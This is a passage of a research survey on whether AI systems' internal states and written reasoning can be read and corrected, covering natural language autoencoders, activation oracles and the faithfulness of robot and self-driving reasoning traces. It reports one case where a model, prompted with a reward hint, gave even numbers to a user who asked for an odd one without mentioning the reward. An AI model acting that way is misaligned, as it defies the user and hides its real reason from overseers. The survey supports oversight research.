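Suppose activations have only two numbers and are equally often (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rebuilt vectors are not rescaled. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from the mean is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A reconstructor that always returned the mean, whatever the text, would have an FVE of 0. If the explanations let it return (0.6, 0.4) for (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) for (0, 1), the squared error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. If it instead returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared error falls to 0.18 and the FVE rises to 0.64.

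The real systems made a similar improvement. In autoencoders built on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, FVE was typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. FVE grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

Like Cunningham's note-taking scheme, the design turns a state into text and then back into a state, but the training doesn't change the language model under study. That model doesn't have to plan from its own notes, so it cannot develop the crude second way of planning that was a risk for Cunningham's agent. It also isn't rewarded for keeping its activations easy to describe.

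### What the explanations revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the text explanation of its activation already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". To test whether the explanation reflected a real plan, they edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, then added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

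In another test, the prompt included a hint that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. The reward appeared in the explanations, although the model never mentioned it. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations, and adding the difference in the same way, made odd answers much more likely. This is better evidence than the mouse test, where the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely to appear.

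These edits give an operator some control that a readout normally doesn't, because rewriting an explanation could push the machine in the direction of the change. But overwriting a message in Roy and colleagues' agent gives much more control. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation in Opus 4.6 outright with one rebuilt from the edited text, the model's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

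The explanations also contained many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more often correct than names, quotations and other specifics, and a claim that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. During training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. This is sensible advice for researchers who have a transcript and the time to check explanations against it. A robot's owner is in a harder position, because the reliable theme might be "a drink, a doorway and some kind of floor covering", while details such as whether the glass is full or the carpet is new might be unreliable.

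Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the errors by having Claude Opus 4.8 judge each explanation and reward correct claims. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described an academic event that was "likely" at a university, where it had previously named Korean language courses and a particular university. Using the judge only in a short final phase of training made the claims substantially more accurate and lost much less detail.

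Generating explanations also takes a lot of compute. One explanation can run to about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that on three of four collections of conversations, explaining a well-chosen 5% of tokens was almost as likely to turn up a relevant explanation as explaining all of them. A token's place in the structure of the chat was the best guide to whether to explain it, but a robot's stream of camera images has no such structure. In robotics, Fast-ThinkAct has a verbalizer that turns a policy's compressed reasoning into text.

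### Reading the state or rewriting the input

An activation contains a great deal of information about the text the model has just read. A verbalizer could therefore produce a convincing explanation by recovering and paraphrasing that text, without telling the reader anything about what the model was doing with it. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They studied activation oracles, which are related systems that answer questions about another model's activations. A post on the same subject, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the example of a model that mentions modular arithmetic just before it changes its mind. If the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the nearby words.

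Jakkli and colleagues devised three tasks in which recovering the text could not help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them. When asked what answer a model was about to give to a sum, an oracle produced the same few numbers regardless of the sum. They also found that an oracle, being a capable language model itself, can sometimes answer correctly from general knowledge without using the activation. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that popular methods for putting activations into words can pass benchmarks from earlier research without access to the model's internals.

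Natural language autoencoders have a different training objective, but the objection applies to them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that their explanations sometimes quoted the input word for word. They point out that an explanation is too short to reproduce a long context, but it may not need to reproduce all of it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for Claude. Still, it falls within the range the Claude autoencoders reached, so an FVE of this size is not by itself evidence that an explanation contains anything beyond the input.

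Stronger evidence comes from experiments that hold the text fixed and change the model. Torrielli and colleagues used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They gave identical prompts to three versions of each model, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". On the shared text, the verbalizer's explanations mentioned the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another version's at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. The verbalizer had not been trained on any of these fine-tuned versions.

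Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took this further by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for the same text. The subtraction should cancel much of what the text contributes and leave what the fine-tuning changed. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested, and the most informative positions came before the user's message began. They had first checked that the verbalizer can handle arithmetic on activations. Given the activation for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", it should mention "queen". Across thousands of such analogies, it named the right word 80% to 87% of the time at the best position.

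So a verbalizer can read something other than the input, but this doesn't show how much of a typical explanation comes from elsewhere, and a secret word built into a model by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find. Bazzani and Mossing provide a less artificial case. Qwen3-8B identified the age of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's writer and the period of an old book more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the documents themselves. The larger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. The information was therefore in the text, and the explanations revealed what Qwen3-8B had encoded but could not report when asked.

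For a robot, the counterpart of text inversion is a readout that captions the camera image. A readout such as "There is a new carpet past the doorway" might come from the part of the latent state used to plan the route, or from visual detail that the planner never uses. One test, based on Torrielli and colleagues' method, would be to show the same room to two robots, one trained with a penalty for spills and one without, and check whether their readouts differ.

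### What a good reconstruction proves

The reconstructor sees only the explanation, so when it rebuilds an activation well, the explanation must contain information about that activation. This rules out plausible text that would fit any state equally well. Hidden codes are also less of a worry, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording an explanation lowers the FVE only slightly.

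Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from text tests whether the text identifies the activation, and that a text can do so while giving a false account of what the activation does. In their example, one part of an explanation names the apologetic words that trigger the state, and the other describes the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good if the second part were deleted, or replaced with a false statement that happened to produce a similar vector. For the wine robot, the explanation might be "New carpet past the doorway, so the robot will slow down." The mention of carpet could be enough to reconstruct the state, but the owner would be relying on the prediction that the robot will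 slow down.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested part of this argument on an autoencoder for a small open model. The test used the reconstructor to convert several candidate explanations into activations, then selected the explanation whose activation was closest to the true one. It selected the correct explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. When the alternatives were copies of the correct explanation with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it selected the correct one only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare each candidate with the real activation.

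The result fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, but it comes from a single autoencoder, and Denamganaï makes the doubtful assumption that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. These explanations often contain false details, so some of the edits probably replaced one false claim with another, leaving no correct claim for the reconstructor to favor. The changed claims were also about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it, so the experiment doesn't show how the reconstructor would handle claims about what the model intends.

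Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the objective favours truth on average. The trend was noisy, though, and they regard the reconstruction as weak evidence about whether any single claim is true. A better reconstruction also does not reliably mean a more useful explanation. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, results on every test of usefulness improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. They suggest this happened because details that helped more in rebuilding the activation replaced details that helped little.

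Testing whether a state does what its explanation claims requires changing the state and observing the effect. The couplet and the odd numbers are tests of this kind, and Šekrst and Geld propose making them routine. An auditor would edit one clause of an explanation and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction doesn't support that clause. If it does, the auditor would add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld point out that even if it does, the added vector may be acting on the model like an extra line in its prompt. The test would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that "belief" or "plan" is the right name for it.

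Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether edits to a prompt would change what a model did. Natural language autoencoders and several other methods that use activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript. An owner who asks whether the robot would still cross the carpet if the glass were full is asking for this kind of prediction.

Robots with world models allow a stricter test than language models do, although none of these experiments tried it. Researchers could run the world model forward from both the original latent state and the rebuilt one and compare the predictions, instead of measuring the distance between the two states. An FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, which could easily include a predicted spill. If the original state leads to red wine on the carpet seven steps later and the rebuilt state leads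 to a full glass, the explanation has lost the fact the owner needed, even if its FVE is high.

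## Does the text a robot writes before acting determine what it does?

In a text-conditioned policy, the robot writes text before it acts, and the component that produces the movement takes that text as input. An operator might therefore be able to correct the movement by correcting the text. But that component also receives the camera image, and if the image is enough to choose a good action, training does little to make the policy use the text. Researchers have measured how much the text affects the movement by changing only the text.

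### How the camera image gets round the text

Many robots divide the work between two models. A planner, usually a general vision-language model, looks at the scene and writes a short subtask such as "pick up the glass". A controller, which is a VLA, carries out the subtask, and then the planner writes the next one. RT-H (2024) and Hi Robot (2025) are early examples. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, describe all such systems with one formula. Write I for the owner's instruction, l for the written subtask, o for the observation and a for the action. Leaving out the planner's memory of earlier images, the formula is

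π(a | o, I) = sum over l of π_controller(a | o, l) · π_planner(l | o, I)

The owner's instruction can reach the controller only through the subtask, but information about the scene also reaches it directly through o, which appears in the controller's term. If the wine robot's planner writes "carry the glass to the living room", the controller chooses the route from its own camera images, so the owner can't tell from the subtask whether the robot will cross the carpet. The subtask also goes out of date, because the controller keeps receiving new images between calls to the planner. Hu and colleagues recommend calling the planner about every four to eight seconds.

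The written subtasks influence what these robots do. Hu and colleagues kept the controller and instruction the same and found that adding their best planner raised success on long simulated tasks from 25% to 67%. That planner used simulator data about contact between objects that a real robot would not have. On a real robot, the controller placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on the correct plates with a version of the planner that lacked this data, and 3 with no planner.

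A controller can also become less responsive to text. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one on a single instruction, the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0% because the controller responded less to other instructions. The text never varied during that training, so the controller could do well without using it. An operator reading such a robot's subtasks would see a sensible plan and no sign that the controller was ignoring it.

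The other common design is a single policy that writes a reasoning trace and then acts. Embodied Chain-of-Thought introduced this approach for robot arms in 2024. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, DeepThinkVLA. It names the objects in view, writes what to do next, such as "Turn the knob on the stove", and produces ten motor commands in one step before writing a new trace. The camera images, the instruction and the trace are all in the policy's context when it produces the commands, so the commands can depend on any of them.

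NVIDIA's Alpamayo has the same kind of bypass. In the robot system from *Guide, Think, Act*, the bypass carries information that the trace could not include. The system's reasoning component receives one external camera view, while its action component also receives the wrist camera's view and the arm's position. If only the wrist camera shows that the glass is slipping, the robot can respond, but the trace can't include the slip.

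### Overwriting the text

Foutter and colleagues write their strict definition of faithfulness as an intervention. Suppose a trace has K stages, ending in a named manoeuvre z_K, and someone replaces stage k with a different text, z_k′. In a faithful policy,

p( a | do(z_k = z_k′), o, earlier stages ) = average of p( a | z_K ) over the later stages that follow from z_k′

The "do" means that someone has forced the change from outside, and everything after it must follow from the new text. A policy with a bypass has no guarantee of passing this test. Researchers can still overwrite its text and measure how far the action moves, and in which direction. (Policies that reason in latent states have no text to overwrite.)

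It is much easier to check whether the text and the action agree. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy must pass this check, assuming a perfect judge of agreement. If the path depends only on the words "turn right", it will be a right turn. But a policy can pass the check without being faithful. The image of a carpet edge might cause the wine robot to write "carpet edge ahead, slow down" and, independently, cause it to slow down. If its owner changed the sentence to "clear floor ahead, keep going", the robot would still slow down.

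The driving model ORION behaves much like this. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a driving simulator alongside two versions of Alpamayo. As the car approached pedestrians, stopped cars, traffic lights and stop signs, ORION's stated intention agreed with its speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement ranged from 13% to 100%. Yet the meaning of ORION's text did not affect its path, even though the higher agreement made the text seem more trustworthy. When the researchers replaced ORION's text throughout one drive with a passage it had written before braking in another, the distance it planned to cover in three seconds fell by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres. An operator who corrected a sentence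 would therefore have no way to predict the result.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, inserted text about a pedestrian or a car in the way shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Its agreement score was low partly because the car slowed to a crawl well before the hazard, while the text still called for deceleration.

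The camera images limited the text's influence. When a stopped car filled the lane, a false statement that the road was clear had no effect. When the hazard was less obvious, wrong text could override the images and cause a collision. Nguyen and colleagues regard the size of these effects as an upper bound, because Alpamayo learned from real footage and probably gets less information from simulated images, which would increase the text's influence.

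### Text and cameras on real roads

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran the overwriting test on recordings of real driving. A policy may react to any new wording, so they compared each change of meaning with a paraphrase of the original trace:

effect = (shift in path after a change of meaning) − (shift in path after a paraphrase)

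Three ways of changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved its path by an average of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.64 metres, measured between matching points on the old and new paths. Blanking the cameras moved the path 3.28 metres, so changing the text had 14% to 19% as much effect. Deleting the text or replacing it with full stops affected ORION and another driving model, AutoVLA, more than most changes to its meaning did.

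These percentages show that the cameras matter more than the text, but they don't measure how closely the car follows the text. If the text changed from "nudge left" to "nudge right", a car that followed it exactly might shift its path by only a metre or so, whereas a car without images could end up far from its original path.

A more informative test is whether the car goes where its text says. Manalu and colleagues collected the scenes in which an unedited trace specified left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than chance would predict. The median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart. Bends in the road may explain some of this, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand curve still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. Even so, someone who read "nudge left" would have learned almost nothing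 about which side the path would end on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings, but most changes to the text's meaning affected the path only weakly. ORION's text also agreed well with its path while having little influence on it.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object named in a trace as the reason for the decision. The new traces no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging because it means the text responds to changes in the scene. However, the paths did not always change when the text did. In one scene, removing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo's trace from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but the path stayed about the same.

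Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found a related gap when they compared models. They asked the models which things in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if those things changed. Models that answered better were no better at predicting a path for the changed scene. With only ten driving models, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but good answers are a poor guide to how well a model drives.

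### Training the text and the action to agree

Developers can also train a model to make its actions depend more on its text. Alpamayo 1.5 went through reinforcement learning that was partly meant to align its text with its driving. Nguyen and colleagues found that overwriting the text had three to five times less effect on the earlier Alpamayo-R1 than on version 1.5. They credit the additional training, but they also report that version 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and learned from more data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

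Better driving after reinforcement learning does not mean that the reasoning has improved. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare the reasoning traces that Alpamayo produced before and after this training on 200 driving samples. The annotator judged whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version's sideways position improved most reliably where its trace was also better. But its path often improved where the trace had not changed, where neither trace fitted the scene, and even where the earlier trace was better. The results were inconclusive in several of these groups, and the study did not overwrite the traces to see whether the paths changed, so it can't establish how the model chose its paths. The results are still a good reason not to treat a lower path error as evidence about the trace.

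Foutter and colleagues then rewarded consistency directly. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge whether five pairs were consistent: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the named manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. A trace counts as consistent only if all five pairs pass. They trained a driving model with different rewards on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

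| Reward during reinforcement learning | Average path error (lower is better) | Fully consistent traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with an expert's reasoning, judged by a general model | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Training the driving model with Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent traces, but its path error was about 4% higher than when it was trained for path accuracy alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and judged the final traces, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce traces that Gemini rates highly. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

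A deeper problem is that a policy can earn this reward without letting the text determine its path. It can instead choose the path from the images and get better at writing text that fits. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistent traces don't rule this out, and they did not overwrite the trained model's traces to see whether its path changed. In a separate test, they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio both recognised the hazard in its text and planned a suitable response in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes compared with three.

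### Correcting the name of the goal

The best-known evidence that people can correct a robot through its trace comes from the original Embodied Chain-of-Thought work. Trinh and colleagues report that rewriting the trace once per attempt, based on human feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. In those attempts, the instruction was correct but the robot had reasoned badly about it.

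Trinh and colleagues tested what happens when the instruction and the trace name different objects. They ran DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten take place in the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the camera image alone which one to do. A program swapped object names in the instruction, in the trace or in neither, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The robot made 600 attempts under each of four conditions, and an attempt counted as a success only if it completed the original task.

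| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The robot's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | The robot's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Correct, based on the original instruction | 59.3% |

The main test compared the last two rows, and Trinh and colleagues settled on their analysis before running it. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both cases, but the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points. Success rose in all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. This is strong evidence that the content of the trace affects what DeepThinkVLA does. If the trace had only restated what was visible in the image, replacing it would have made no difference.

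Even with the correct trace, the robot's success rate was 38.0 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points, so the instruction itself probably had more influence than they expected. They note that the conflict between the two texts may also have lowered the success rate, and that their method of inserting the trace duplicated the markers around it, with unknown effects.

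Some of the 47.8-point recovery may have come from removing a misleading trace rather than supplying a correct one. The swap left the verbs unchanged, so the robot could still infer the stove from "turn on the cream cheese box." Trinh and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by giving the robot the wrong instruction and no trace.

A wrongly named object is easy for an operator to correct. If the wine robot writes that it will fetch the white wine, its owner can spot the mistake and knows what to write instead. Other errors are harder to fix in words, such as taking the wrong one of two identical glasses. For these, *Guide, Think, Act* lets a person mark a point, a box or a path on the camera image. The robot then uses the mark as an additional input when it writes its trace. The person can also add a mark partway through a task, after noticing that the robot has picked out the wrong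 object.

### Correcting the reasoning as the robot writes it

People can't rewrite every reasoning trace by hand. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a system called TRUST that finds and corrects errors automatically. Such corrections are useful only if the text is actionable, meaning that changing it changes the robot's behaviour as intended. They also require what the paper calls correctability, the ability to detect and improve bad reasoning while the policy is writing it.

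TRUST is a second model that receives the words written so far and the same camera images as the policy, and estimates the probability V that the finished trace will be correct. To train it, Karnik and colleagues sampled six traces for each scene, kept the scenes in which the traces contradicted one another, and had a vision-language model label each trace. A correct trace had to describe the scene accurately and propose suitable behaviour.

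When V falls below a threshold, TRUST considers the ten likeliest next tokens. For each token w, it estimates the log-odds g(w) that the trace will end up correct if w comes next, and changes the token's probability:

new probability of w ∝ (policy's probability of w) × exp( β · (g(w) − average g) )

β sets the strength of the correction. It was 15 for driving, so a token with log-odds 0.1 above the average has its weight multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5. TRUST leaves the policy unchanged, so any change in how the car drives must come through the text.

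In driving, the text could be corrected. TRUST raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's traces that Claude Opus 5 judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. It fixed 76% of the wrong traces and introduced errors into 5.6% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stricter judge, found a similar improvement on a smaller sample, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

The corrections also changed the driving. Karnik and colleagues ran 888 simulated clips, including 300 hard ones in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from a human driver's path. On the hard clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, a relative reduction of 30.4%. Across all 888 clips, it fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. These rates imply 14 fewer collisions on the hard clips and 6 more on the other 588. Because the hard clips were chosen for the uncorrected car's failures, some of which will have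 been bad luck, any second run would tend to look better on them. As a partial check, a comparison method that picked the best of four complete traces using TRUST's own scores left the collision rate on the hard clips unchanged, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

The car's braking is more direct evidence of actionability. On the hard clips, TRUST increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second, so the car slowed at least as much per statement as before. In one case, Alpamayo was about to drive through a junction because of a green light for traffic going straight on. When the trace instead included the yellow arrow for its own left turn, the car planned to stop.

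Karnik and colleagues got a very different result when they then applied TRUST to DeepThinkVLA. The accuracy of claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the accuracy of claims about what it should do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 attempts at simulated tasks, the robot's success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections still changed what the robot did, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

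The robot's finger movements often did not match its text. When a trace included an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved that way during the next ten commands in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Barely moving isn't necessarily a failure, because the arm may have to reach the object first, but the opposite movements are hard to explain this way. With TRUST, the fingers moved as described in the trace in 14.0% of cases and the opposite way in 10.4%.

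### Why two tests of the same robot disagree

Trinh and colleagues call DeepThinkVLA's trace a working way to control the robot, while Karnik and colleagues found that correcting it made no difference to success. Much of the disagreement comes from the groups correcting different parts of the trace. Trinh and colleagues restored the name of the goal object, which the robot could not get from the image or from its instruction, which named the wrong object. In Karnik and colleagues' study, TRUST mainly improved statements about the grip and the next movement. DeepThinkVLA has a camera on its wrist, so it can probably see whether it is holding something, and the bypass makes the sentence about its grip redundant.

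Roy and colleagues saw the same pattern in the agent that searched for ducks, which didn't use its own messages while its memory contained the same information. Trinh and colleagues' results on other groups of tasks are also consistent with this pattern. Swapping the names in the trace while keeping the instruction correct lowered the score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal in an earlier run, but by only 3 to 6 points on three groups where the scene reveals more of the task.

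The distinction between the goal and the grip can't be the whole explanation. Karnik and colleagues also altered one kind of claim in the traces at a time, over 100 attempts each. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts with the original traces, 87% with altered object identities, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace, so wrong object names did no detectable harm. But the instruction was always correct in these attempts, so the robot could still get the right goal from it. In Trinh and colleagues' main comparison, the instruction was wrong and only the trace named the right object.

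Trinh and colleagues also swapped names in the trace while keeping the instruction correct, and performance fell by about 8 points on average across their four groups of tasks. Karnik and colleagues' estimate for altered object names ranges from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. If Karnik and colleagues' 100 attempts covered the four groups evenly, the two results still disagree slightly. The two teams may have altered the names differently, and 100 attempts is a small sample.

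The most plausible reading is that DeepThinkVLA uses its trace mostly for information it lacks elsewhere. If so, the wine robot's owner could expect "the red bottle, not the white one" to work when the robot has misunderstood her request. She should expect less from "there is a carpet edge in front of you" if the robot's camera already shows the edge and its policy has learned to drive over such things. But she needs the second kind of correction to protect her carpet. Alpamayo shows that a policy can act on text about things its cameras can see, at least when those things don't dominate the view. Training the reasoning and actions to agree may be part of the reason, but it isn't sufficient, since DeepThinkVLA's developers also used reinforcement learning to strengthen that link.

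### Choosing actions that match the plan

Another approach leaves the policy as it is and rejects actions that don't fit the text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot policy whose written plans were correct on every familiar task in one of their tests. Most of its failures came from the movements. For example, it would write that it needed to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, runs each time the policy writes a new step of its plan:

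1. The policy generates ten candidate action sequences for that step.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted result with the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed the comparison methods by up to 15 points. When the experimenters changed the background and the camera angle, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 points ahead of the next best method.

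In SEAL, the plan would still decide which of the policy's actions the robot carried out even if the policy ignored the plan completely. An operator who edited the plan could in principle change the selection, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. Like other systems that choose among candidates, SEAL fails if none of them does what the text says. It also needs accurate predictions, which the experiments took from copies of the simulator in which the robot was working. A robot in a house would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

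The comparison with the plan is also coarse. To save time, GPT-4o receives only the first image of the task, the predicted final image and the written step. If the step is "take the wine to the living room", a sequence that ends with the robot holding the glass beside its owner would probably pass, even if the robot spilled wine on the way, unless the stain or the missing wine was visible in the final image.

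## What language leaves out and how much it slows a machine down

A strict language bottleneck would make sure a robot acts on its text, but the robot would lose any detail the words left out, such as the exact width of a doorway, the force of its grip or a small chance of a jolt. It would also have to write before every movement. Keeping the bypass around the text preserves most of the detail, but the robot still spends time writing.

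### How much a short text can hold

Suppose the wine robot writes 30 tokens, or about two short sentences, and picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the text can carry at most

30 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 449 bits

Ordinary prose carries far less, because grammar and context make most words partly predictable. If each token were one of 16 equally likely options, the same 30 tokens would carry 30 × 4 = 120 bits.

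DeepThinkVLA, the robot policy from the previous section, produces ten motor commands at a time, each with seven values. The table compares the text with a set of commands that size, at 8 bits per value, and with a latent state of 1,024 numbers, at 16 bits each.

| What carries the information | Most it can hold |
|---|---|
| 30 tokens with 16 plausible choices each | 120 bits |
| 30 tokens with 32,000 choices each | 449 bits |
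| Ten motor commands of seven values | 560 bits |
| Latent state of 1,024 numbers | 16,384 bits |

These are capacities, and a robot may need much less. Motor commands usually change smoothly from one step to the next, and much of a latent state may have no bearing on the next movement. In a strict bottleneck, though, the limit on the text is also a limit on how much the action can depend on the scene. Write I(o; a) for the number of bits that the action a reveals about the observation o, and z for the text. Then

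I(o; a) ≤ I(o; z) ≤ 449 bits

Two scenes that produce the same text must also produce the same action probabilities. The part of the robot that turns text into movement can add only typical detail, like the finger pressures that Cunningham's decoder had to fill in. If the doorway is four centimetres narrower than usual and the text doesn't mention it, the robot will steer as if it were the usual width.

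The limit does not apply to a policy that also receives the camera image. The policy can get the width of the doorway from the image, so the text only has to add things like the choice of route. But the robot can then also act on the image without following the text.

A longer text can hold more, up to about 3,740 bits at 250 tokens, but the robot needs more time to write it. The robot could also write exact numbers, as RT-2 does, but the owner would learn almost nothing from them. A readable text therefore has to leave out some detail even when there is room for it.

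In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that a written step such as "finish the first subtask" covers many action chunks, so it gives little guidance about the movement needed right now. They also argue that language conveys geometry and dynamics poorly. Their policy instead produces up to two "continuous thoughts", each compressed to 128 numbers. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model has to be able to act on these thoughts. On simulated tasks with changed objects, layouts, instructions or goals, the policy succeeded 64.0% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. When the objects had moved, success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%. The main comparison did not include a version of the same model that reasoned in text, so it is stronger evidence for their alternative than for their objections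 to language.

### Time spent writing

A language model writes one token per pass through the network, so the delay grows with the length of the text. Lu, You and colleagues (2026) found in *TacitVLA* that writing took 53% to 70% of the time per decision in two reasoning policies they trained. They also cite measurements in which Embodied Chain-of-Thought policies made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same architecture on the same hardware without writing. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) calls written reasoning "a poor fit" for robot control and replaces it with selected visual evidence. It reports 0.367 seconds per step, compared with 8.377 seconds for Embodied Chain-of-Thought.

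A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. In Karnik and colleagues' experiments, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.27 seconds per step while TRUST monitored and corrected its text, and in that time the car would cover about 32 metres. The experiment ran in simulation on a data-centre processor, and nobody had optimised the combination for a car, so this is not the delay of a deployed system. NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 on a test vehicle, in which time the car would cover 1.4 metres. Neither figure includes the time a person would need to read the text.

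A robot that has time to wait can instead do all its writing before it moves. The system in *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) spends about ten seconds producing a complete plan in words and pictures, then acts ten times a second. This could help oversight, because the owner could read the whole plan while the robot was still in the kitchen. But the system can fail when an object slips, when the scene changes after planning, or when something it needs was out of view at the start, as the carpet is from the kitchen.

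### Reasoning in latent states

Another way to save time is to keep the intermediate reasoning but not put it into words. Researchers have compared this latent reasoning with written reasoning in several robot policies, though their comparisons control for different factors.

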